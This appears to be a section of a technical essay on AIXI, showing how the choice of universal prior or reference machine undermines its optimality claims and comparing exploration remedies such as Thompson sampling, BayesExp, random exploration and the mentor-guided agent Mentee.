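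Laplace's rule, the estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2) from the bandit example, gives a simple case. If we always choose the bit that the rule makes less likely, and choose 0 when there is a tie, we get 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit of this simple pattern a probability above 1/2. Another computable predictor, which learns how often the bit changes, gives the correct next bit a probability that approaches 1, so the two predictors disagree forever on the same data.

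A defender of the universal prior thus faces a dilemma. The convergence theorem holds for the uncomputable prior, but no physical agent can use that prior. An agent can use a computable approximation, but then differences due to the choice of language or approximation method may never disappear. We could use only approximations that do come to agree, but they would all rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

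The dilemma overstates how much the uncomputable prior protects an agent that chooses its own actions, because universal priors need not come to agree about the results of actions the agent never takes. This would not surprise subjective Bayesians, who take a prior to express someone's assumptions about the world. On their view, the low probability of hell under a prior built from an ordinary programming language is also an assumption, and whoever builds the agent has to defend it with reasons from outside the mathematics of universal priors.

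## What the result means for claims that AIXI is optimal

No reference machine makes AIXI explore enough to succeed in every computable environment, though a well-chosen one may keep hell improbable. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended the proof to any fixed prior. This failure doesn't involve hell and would remain even if someone found a natural reference machine.

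### An agent that settles for what it has

A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if its value converges to the best achievable value in every environment of the class, so early mistakes don't count against it. In Leike's restatement of Orseau's theorem, if a class contains all computable environments and an agent is Bayes-optimal for a prior with positive weights on that class, then the class contains an environment in which the agent's value is exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value at every step from some t₀ on.

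The proof starts with a simpler environment, μ, in which the agent has a home and two actions. Staying at home gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring sends the agent down a corridor where every reward is 0, whatever it does, until it returns home. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor is just long enough that all rewards after its end add at most 1/t to the value. With γ = 0.99, the corridor is 459 steps long at t = 100 and 688 steps long at t = 1,000. The best policy in μ is to stay at home forever, which has value 1/2.

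Suppose the agent never stopped exploring in μ, however rarely it did so. Each time it starts exploring, its true value is at most 1/t, which shrinks towards 0. By on-policy value convergence, the value the agent predicts for its own policy approaches the true value, so its predicted value at the times it starts exploring would also have to approach 0.

But the predicted value can't fall that far. Since μ is deterministic, its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Staying at home is worth 1/2 in μ, so its value under the mixture is at least w(μ)/2, and the agent's preferred plan is worth at least as much. This contradicts the previous step, so the agent explores only finitely often. Let t₀ be a step after its last trip, when it is home and never leaves again.

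Now change the environment from t₀ on, so that exploring pays 1 at every step forever. The agent never notices. Its history is the same as in μ, because it no longer explores and staying still pays 1/2. It therefore stays at home with a value of 1/2, while the best achievable value is 1. The changed environment is computable because its program only has to contain the number t₀, even if nobody can work out what that number is. (The discount function must also be computable, so that a program can calculate the length of the corridor.)

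Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. In the example, at step 100, a failed trip is worth at most 0.01, a successful one is worth 1, and staying is worth 0.5. An agent that is sure of the value of staying sets off only if it thinks the trip has at least a 49.5% chance of success. Each failure therefore roughly halves the total weight of the environments that fit the history, much as each error did for Solomonoff's predictor. If μ has weight 2^(−20), the agent can make at most 20 failed trips after step 100.

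The strong version of asymptotic optimality requires a policy's value to converge to the optimal value with probability 1 in every computable environment. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this requirement. A weaker version requires only that the gap between the two values, averaged over time, shrink to zero. Other agents can meet this condition under suitable discounting, but AIXI can't, because its gap can stay at 1/2, in which case the average also approaches 1/2.

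Hutter had earlier proved the *self-optimising theorem*, which is roughly that if some sequence of policies comes to do as well as possible in every environment of a class, then so does the Bayes-optimal policy. The sequence must approach the best value in all the environments after the same history, and the conclusion holds only for that history. Leike writes that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's original statement did not make clear which policy produces the history. The theorem does not give AIXI this stronger guarantee in the class of all computable environments, because no such sequence exists for AIXI's own history.

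### Why a better prior helps with only one of the failures

With a dogmatic prior, we choose the prior first, and the agent then fails in a wide range of environments, including ones as simple as a choice between two levers. It may never explore. In Orseau's theorem, we choose the environment after the prior and tailor it to the agent. The agent explores for a while, then stops and misses a later change, but it still collects half of the maximum reward.

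Neither of Orseau's environments contains a trap, because every corridor leads home. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because a more patient agent faces a longer corridor. The agent's prior gives some weight to a change at every possible date, but the combined probability of these changes stays too low to justify another trip.

A better machine could therefore prevent the failure with the levers but not the one with the corridor. The failure with the levers can also be much worse, because a dogmatic prior can keep an agent close to the worst possible performance. Leike and Hutter make this precise using a measure of intelligence that AIXI is supposed to maximize.

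### Intelligence scores that depend on the prior

Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure averages an agent's value over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. With the weights of a universal prior, the *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ),

where all values are those at the start. (The original version covers only computable environments and has no explicit discounting.) The score of a policy is thus its value under the mixture ξ. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest such value, so it gets the highest score, provided that the agent and the measure use the same prior.

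No agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because one environment in the class always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the agent does. If each has a weight of 0.001, all scores lie between 0.001 and 0.999.

When the priors differ, AIXI can score almost as badly as possible. The policy that earns the least reward under ξ is the one AIXI would follow if we replaced every reward r by 1 − r. Leike and Hutter call this policy AIXI's twin sister. It is not computable, but a table can list its actions for the first 459 steps, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow that table. At γ = 0.99, the resulting agent is within 0.01 of the lowest possible score under ξ, although it has the highest possible score under its own prior.

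The twin steers towards histories with hardly any reward, so a failure this severe needs an extreme prior. A prior that divides the ordinary weights by only 200 can't enforce such a bad policy for long.

Changing the measure is an easier way to make AIXI score badly than changing the agent. Suppose AIXI, with whatever prior, starts by pulling the left lever. A measure can give weight 0.999 to an environment where this first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven, and divide the remaining 0.001 among all environments in the usual proportions. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with the right lever scores at least 0.999. The same construction works against every agent whose first action is fixed in advance, so it shows a weakness of the measure more than of AIXI.

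We can also make any computable policy π look intelligent, however foolish it is, by measuring intelligence with the dogmatic prior for π. AIXI with that prior has the highest score and imitates π to within ε, so π's score is within ε of the highest. Leike and Hutter note that this can make "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. The highest score may be low, since nearly all the weight is on an environment in which no policy beats π. We can bring π's score close to 1 by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives reward 1 at every step until the agent first deviates from π, and 0 from then on.

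The invariance theorem only weakly limits how much a policy's score depends on the choice of universal machine. If one machine can run another's programs with c extra bits, a policy's score can be lower on the first machine by a factor of up to 2^c. For example, a score of 0.9 on the ordinary machine guarantees a score of only about 0.007 on the dogmatic machine that reads seven extra bits.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *balanced Pareto optimal*, which means that the weighted sum, over all environments, of the differences between its value and any other policy's is never negative. This sum is the difference between the two policies' intelligence scores, so being balanced Pareto optimal is equivalent to having the highest intelligence score, and it depends on the prior in the same way.

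### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This definition doesn't involve a prior, and Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI satisfies it for any universal prior. According to *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, this result strengthened a common impression that AIXI was the best intelligent agent possible.

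AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too. Suppose some policy σ beats a policy π in at least one environment and never does worse. Then there is a history that both can reach and after which they choose different actions. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and 0 forever otherwise. σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

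Both policies earn the same rewards until they first choose different actions. From then on, π gets a reward of 1 at every step and σ gets 0, so σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action.

For example, suppose π always pulls the left lever for a reward of 0.3, while σ always pulls the right one for 0.9. In π's buddy environment, pulling left first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and pulling right first leads to hell. This environment may be very improbable, but Pareto optimality doesn't depend on probability, so one environment where π does better is enough to prevent σ from dominating it. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal in the same sense as an agent that does nothing. Since the buddy environment has only finitely many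 states, the argument also applies to classes much smaller than AIXI's. Leike extends it to policies that choose their actions at random.

Another standard that uses no prior is too strict for any agent to meet. An agent's *regret* after m steps is the best policy's total reward minus the agent's own, and the standard requires regret to grow more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Consider two environments in which the first action leads to either heaven or hell, with the levers assigned in opposite ways. An agent that pulls the left lever first with probability p has an expected regret of pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other. At least one of these is m/2 or more, so every agent, including AIXI, fails the standard in at least one of the two environments.

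### A guarantee for a computable version

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. It uses programs that output both an action and an estimate of the value they will achieve. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program never overestimates its value, and at each step it takes the action of the verified program with the highest estimate. AIXItl is meant to do at least as well as any program that has such a proof and stays within given limits on time and length.

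Leike shows that this design can also fail with a bad choice of machine, which gives what he calls the *Gödel prior*. The machine first searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out the impossible value. AIXItl therefore can't verify any program, and the list of programs it may follow stays empty however much time we allow. The prior weights of the environments don't change, so someone who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

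### Whether the agent makes a mistake

In 2005 Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Ten years later, Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no nontrivial optimality result left that is independent of the prior. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, but they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

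*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, puts more trust in the universal prior, describing it as motivated from first principles and "not an arbitrary choice". It claims that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. This is true, but it is equally true of an AIXI with the dogmatic prior, which does nothing because it expects any other action to lead to hell. First principles may support giving more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the choice of universal machine, which those principles don't settle.

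The paper partly accepts this point, noting that many people consider the choice of universal Turing machine irrelevant in the limit but that it may matter in practice. That is a fair summary for a predictor, but the choice also matters in the limit for an agent that never tries the right action.

Some readers deny that the agent makes any mistake. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau writes that AIXI can be suboptimal but that its behaviour is "still the most rational one". The corridor example supports this view. To explore there, an agent would have to accept almost no reward for its entire horizon in exchange for a chance of success that it considers well below one half. In Orseau's environment, the agent does badly because it declines a bet that looks bad under any prior that doesn't expect the change.

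The forum reader who saw nothing wrong with AIXI's behaviour in Armstrong's example took a similar view. But if a dogmatic agent stays with a lever that gives a reward of 0.3 when the other gives 0.9, it gets 0.6 less at every step, whatever anyone believes. We can call this outcome bad without calling the agent's calculation irrational, but to call its choice a mistake, we also have to criticise the prior.

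Cole Wyeth, another co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, does not think the result is a serious obstacle to the theory. In Wyeth's view, no prior represents pure ignorance, and the choice of machine encodes some knowledge. Wyeth considers it reasonable for an agent to refuse a test it judges too risky, and regards this as a feature of AIXI. Wyeth also points out that the agent could correct its beliefs if somebody gave it suitable data.

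This argument is a good defence of caution in general, but it justifies refusing a test only if the probability of disaster has a better source than the arbitrary choice of a programming language. One machine can make an agent certain that only the left lever is safe, and another can make it just as certain that only the right one is. No observation supports either belief, so they hardly count as knowledge.

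Others, like Dai, blame the requirement that the prior be universal, which they consider too weak. One participant in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* illustrated why we can't avoid the problem by demanding more exploration. Suppose that two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and that the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, which no safe observation can settle. Requiring the experiment regardless of the prior would be reckless, but always forbidding such experiments would sometimes mean giving up large benefits to avoid a danger that didn't exist.

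This view requires a way to tell good priors from bad ones, which data alone can't provide. Another participant proposed judging a prior by how much probability it gives to the actual world. By that test, the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 is barely worse than the original. When the agent follows the prescribed policy, the dogmatic prior assigns its record 0.505 times the probability that the original does, a loss of slightly less than one bit. The loss stays the same however long the record gets, because the two priors differ only in what they predict after a deviation from the policy, and the agent never deviates.

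## Supplying data or adding exploration to free the agent

An agent with a dogmatic prior lacks evidence about what happens when it deviates from the policy that is optimal under that prior. Somebody else can provide that evidence, or a designer can change the agent's rule for choosing actions so that it sometimes deviates anyway.

### One forced deviation

Bayes' rule uses the action that occurred, whoever chose it, so an operator can override the agent for one step and let it see the result. Suppose the dogmatic prior has ε = 0.01 and the prescribed policy π always pulls the left lever. The special hell environment ν then has a posterior weight of 99.01%, and the ordinary mixture ξ has 0.99%. The operator makes the agent pull the right lever, which gives a reward of 0.9. After any deviation from π, ν produces only a reward of 0 and one fixed observation, so this result had probability 0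 under ν, and the weight of ν drops to 0. From then on, the agent acts exactly like an AIXI that started with the ordinary prior and saw the same history.

Even a reward of 0 would free the agent. If ξ gave that reward a probability of 1/2, the weight of ν would rise to 99.50%, but the threat would no longer affect the agent's choices, just as after a voluntary deviation.

The self-optimising theorem supports this remedy more generally, because it allows one policy to produce the history from which another learns. Leike concludes that a Bayesian agent can learn enough to act optimally from the history of a policy that explores enough. A natural choice for the exploring policy is an *information-seeking agent*, which ignores rewards and picks the actions from which it expects to learn most. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

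This suggests seeking information until some step t and then switching to AIXI. Leike explains that this fails because the agent should switch when AIXI's value is close enough to the best achievable value, and checking this requires knowing the true environment.

### Threats that begin after the training

A dogmatic prior can exploit the same difficulty. Let ν_T behave like ξ until step T, whatever the agent does. From step T on, ν_T sends the agent to hell as soon as the agent departs from π. A program for ν_T only needs to add a step counter to a program for ν, so ν_T is also lower semicomputable. By the mixing lemma, ½ν_T + (ε/2)ξ is a universal mixture.

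Before step T, ν_T and ξ give the same probability to every result of every action, so no training in that period can change the ratio of their weights. Suppose T is 1,001 and an operator forces the agent to pull the right lever a thousand times. The agent learns that this lever has always paid 0.9, but at step 1,001 it switches to the left lever, which pays 0.3, and stays there.

The amount of training needed depends on how the prior distributes weight over the steps at which threats start. Suppose ξ has 1% of the weight, and the threat that starts at step T has a fraction 1/(T(T + 1)) of the other 99%. A forced deviation at step n that doesn't lead to hell refutes every threat that has started by then. The remaining threats have a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the original 99%, so the odds of hell fall from 99:1 to 99/(n + 1):1. The odds are even if the deviation happens at step 98, and 1:100 if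 it happens at step 9,899. Long enough training therefore works against this prior, but no length fixed in advance works against every prior.

If the agent's observations show that an operator has taken control, an environment can also exempt forced actions from its threat and send the agent to hell only for deviations that occur without this signal.

Participants in the 2015 forum discussion of Leike and Hutter's result disagreed about such training. One wanted to stop looking for a single correct prior and add a phase of pure learning to AI development, in which an operator overrides the agent and makes it produce various outputs. They expected all universal priors to lead to the same result after a long enough phase, but granted that a ridiculous prior would need a ridiculously long one.

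One objection was that it was unclear how the operator would know that the agent had explored enough. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that many good things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No operator would force the agent to test this by blowing up the sun, so the agent would still hold the belief when the training ended, however long it lasted.

The critic added that an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced, while a bad prior can contain beliefs that training never tests and that later cause a disaster. Training would then help only with priors in between, which are known to become good after a certain amount of forced exploration. The critic knew of no proposal for such a prior. The supporter answered that even with the right prior, a real machine could only approximate it at first, so it would still need a learning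 phase. This is a good reason to train an agent, but the operator still wouldn't know when to stop.

Cole Wyeth, who also favours supplying data, lists a related open problem of when a short series of observations can bring the posterior of one universal machine close to that of another. The two constructions above settle special cases. Against ν, a single deviation with a result other than hell's makes the two posteriors agree exactly. No series shorter than T steps is enough against ν_T. The question is still open for two ordinary programming languages.

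### Drawing an environment at random

An agent that never stops exploring doesn't need anyone to guess T. One way to build such an agent is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues present it as a remedy for the failures that bad priors cause.

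With the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.01, the agent draws ν with probability 100/101 and then follows π. It draws an ordinary environment with probability 1/101 (1/100 with the weights in Leike's thesis). If the right lever is better in that environment, the agent pulls it, and the first result that differs from what hell would produce rules out ν.

At γ = 0.99, an effective horizon that leaves out 5% of the discount weight is 299 steps long, so 101 draws take about 30,000 steps. The chance of drawing at least one ordinary environment passes 99% after 463 draws, or about 138,000 steps. The wait is longer if some of the ordinary environments also favour the left lever. The horizon must also lengthen slowly over time, because the method requires the omitted fraction to approach zero. A threat that begins at step T cannot prevent this exploration, since the agent still draws an ordinary environment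 about once in 101 draws after that step.

Leike gives an intuitive argument for why the method works in general. Drawing an environment is harmless if its best policy also does well in the true environment. Some other environments predict more reward than the true environment can give, and the agent discovers this by following their best policies. The rest predict too little reward, and ν is an extreme case. Following the best policy for ν teaches the agent nothing about the threat, but following the best policy for a better environment brings rewards that ν gave probability 0. The true environment's weight doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent keeps having a chance to draw a better environment than ν. This argument is easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In random ones, a good policy can look bad because of bad luck, and the published proof uses a different approach.

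Thompson sampling is provably asymptotically optimal *in mean*, which means that in every environment of the class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. Equivalently, the probability that the gap exceeds any fixed size shrinks to zero. The theorem holds for any countable class of environments, any discount function with a finite sum, and any prior that gives every environment a positive weight.

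The gap itself need not converge to zero. In Leike's counterexample, the agent can collect a reward of 1/2 at every step or set off on a path that might have opened since its last visit. Once it sets off, it follows its sampled policy to the second step, even when turning back would be better. At γ = 0.99 this lowers its value by about 0.005, and it happens infinitely often, though ever more rarely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* also describes Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that the average gap over time converges to zero, but Leike left open whether it has this property.

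The wait for the first deviation depends on how the prior divides its weight, even when its forecasts stay the same. The dogmatic mixture is itself a lower semicomputable environment, so a prior can give it 99.9% of the weight and divide the remaining 0.1% as before. This leaves the overall mixture and AIXI's behaviour unchanged. But Thompson sampling now usually draws the whole dogmatic mixture and acts like dogmatic AIXI. It draws one of the separate ordinary environments only once in about 101,000 draws. Leike uses the same construction to show that Thompson sampling can come arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal value.

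Thompson sampling can also do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. Leike describes a set of bandits in which one known arm gives a reward slightly below 1, one hidden arm gives 1 and all others give 0. If the known arm gives 0.995, the hidden arm is one of a thousand and γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and loses 5 units of reward in a thousand steps. By Leike's estimate, Thompson sampling loses about 500, because it tries about half of the other arms before it finds the right one.

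### Exploring for information

*BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, combines AIXI with the information-seeking agent. It calculates the most it could expect to learn over the next effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, an experiment that settles whether ν or ξ is right gives an expected

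(100/101) log₂(101/100) + (1/101) log₂ 101 ≈ 0.08 bits

of information. An inconclusive experiment gives less. If ξ itself gives hell's result a probability of 1/2, a single deviation gives about 0.035 bits. The agent's experience under π never changes the weights of ν and ξ, so the 0.08 bits that a conclusive test offers never shrink. The limit does, and once it is low enough, the agent explores. The 99% probability of hell doesn't discourage it, because rewards play no part in the decision.

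The table compares the two methods for several values of ε, assuming that an experiment can settle the question and that BayesExp uses the limit 1/√t at step t.

| Threshold ε | Average number of Thompson draws per ordinary environment | Information from a conclusive test | Step at which the limit falls below this amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.44 bits | 6 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.08 bits | 156 |
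| 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.011 bits | about 7,700 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,001 | 0.00002 bits | about 2.2 billion |

The table shows that a more extreme prior delays both methods. Thresholds small enough to keep AIXI stuck forever in many environments, such as 2^(−101), would delay both methods for longer than any machine could run. The table doesn't show that one method is better, because a limit that fell faster would shorten the times in the last column.

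BayesExp is asymptotically optimal in the weak sense if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Geometric discounting meets this condition. A later agent, *Inq*, is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense under geometric or similar discounting. Inq decides at random whether to explore, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from exploring for different lengths of time. It needs some randomness because no deterministic policy can be optimal in the strong sense.

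In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter explain why such agents explore less and less. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. A dogmatic prior made by moving weight to punishing versions of the environments still has finite entropy, so these agents eventually test whether the punishments are real.

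### Random actions

The simplest way to explore is to take a random action now and then. Such an agent is called *ε-greedy*, but ε already stands for the threshold here, so let τ be the probability of a random action at each step. With two levers and τ = 0.0001, a random action pulls the right lever once in 20,000 steps on average. This average is the same whether the threshold of the dogmatic prior is 0.01 or one in a billion, because the random choice doesn't depend on the prior.

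Kim and Lee prove optimality results for two agents of this kind. The first, AIQI, predicts its own future rewards from the history and a candidate action, without a model of its environment. It then usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With probability 1, its value eventually comes within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable value and stays there. For a tolerance of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.0001.

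The theorem also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. Those probabilities depend on how the agent will act, and therefore on the hypotheses themselves. One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

In the proof, a little randomness extends what the agent learns about its own policy to other policies. With two actions, the agent takes each one with probability at least τ/2, so it carries out any plan of k actions by chance with probability at least (τ/2)^k. A lasting error in the forecast for such a plan would therefore cause a lasting, perhaps very small, error in the forecast for the agent's own policy. Since the error for its own policy shrinks to zero, the error for every plan up to a fixed length does too. For the tolerance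 and discount factor above, the proof uses plans of about 390 steps, and (τ/2)^390 is less than 10^(−1,600), so the guarantee holds only in the limit.

The second agent is a version of *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour, and picks the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as its self-model predicts. The original argument for its optimality relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee, following Wyeth, consider unjustified. Instead of making these assumptions, they add random actions to the agent, so their theorem applies only to the modified version. A dogmatic prior could keep the original agent following π if its self-model also predicted that it would, but a random action eventually frees the modified agent.

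Because the exploration rate τ is constant, neither agent ever stops making random mistakes, so the theorems allow a tolerance. Lowering the rate over time can leave too little exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter mention changes that an agent can notice only at exponentially rarer moments. Suppose that an action reveals such a change only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and that the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. The expected number of random actions at those moments is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1 over the agent's whole life.

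Random actions also don't remove the need for supplied data. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to learn from another policy's history in cases where AIXI would succeed, because AIQI learns how much each action was worth when the other policy chose the steps that followed. If a teacher pulls a good lever and then wastes a hundred steps, AIQI learns to expect little from that lever, even though it could use the following steps better itself.

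### When the hell is real

All these agents eventually test the threat, whether or not it is true. Suppose that ν is the true environment and the left lever gives a reward of 0.3. AIXI with the dogmatic prior keeps receiving 0.3 forever. Thompson sampling pulls the right lever at some point and gets nothing from then on, and no observation before that pull could have shown that the threat was real.

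The agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the standard compares its value with the best value achievable from its current position, and in hell every policy has value 0. Leike therefore warns against taking asymptotic optimality at face value, since it gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. To meet the standard, an agent even has to explore the traps, because they might contain hidden treasure. Leike sums this up in a sentence that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

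*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a formal version of this warning for agents that meet the strong standard. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings the value close to 1 (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to cause its own destruction. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

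The proof reverses the argument behind the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent tries some computable plan only n times in a situation that keeps recurring. Then a computable environment exists that matches the true one until the agent has tried the plan once more, and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. It must therefore try every such plan infinitely often. If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 459. For agents that meet only the weak standard, the theorem has a slightly weaker conclusion, that either the agent is destroyed or destruction stops being regularly accessible.

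Given this result, Cohen, Catt and Hutter find it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring, which agrees with Wyeth's defence of refusing risky tests. They propose a different goal for agents in dangerous environments and describe an agent, *Mentee*, that meets it. Mentee explores by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Otherwise it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, as AIXI does. If its effective horizon is bounded, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor shrinks to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

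Mentee gets its evidence from somebody else, like an agent in a training phase, but nobody has to decide in advance when the phase ends. If a threat begins at step T and Mentee thinks the mentor might pull the right lever after then, it can still expect to learn something by asking the mentor. A mentor who earns 0.9 from the right lever will eventually free Mentee from a dogmatic prior, but one who always pulls the left lever for 0.3 may never do so.

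The guarantee does not cover the danger of Mentee's own choices. The mentor may avoid a harmful sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and Mentee may still choose that sequence if its prior makes it look rewarding. Cohen, Catt and Hutter would prefer a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions as they arise, but they doubt that a mentor could recognise such actions in many complex environments.
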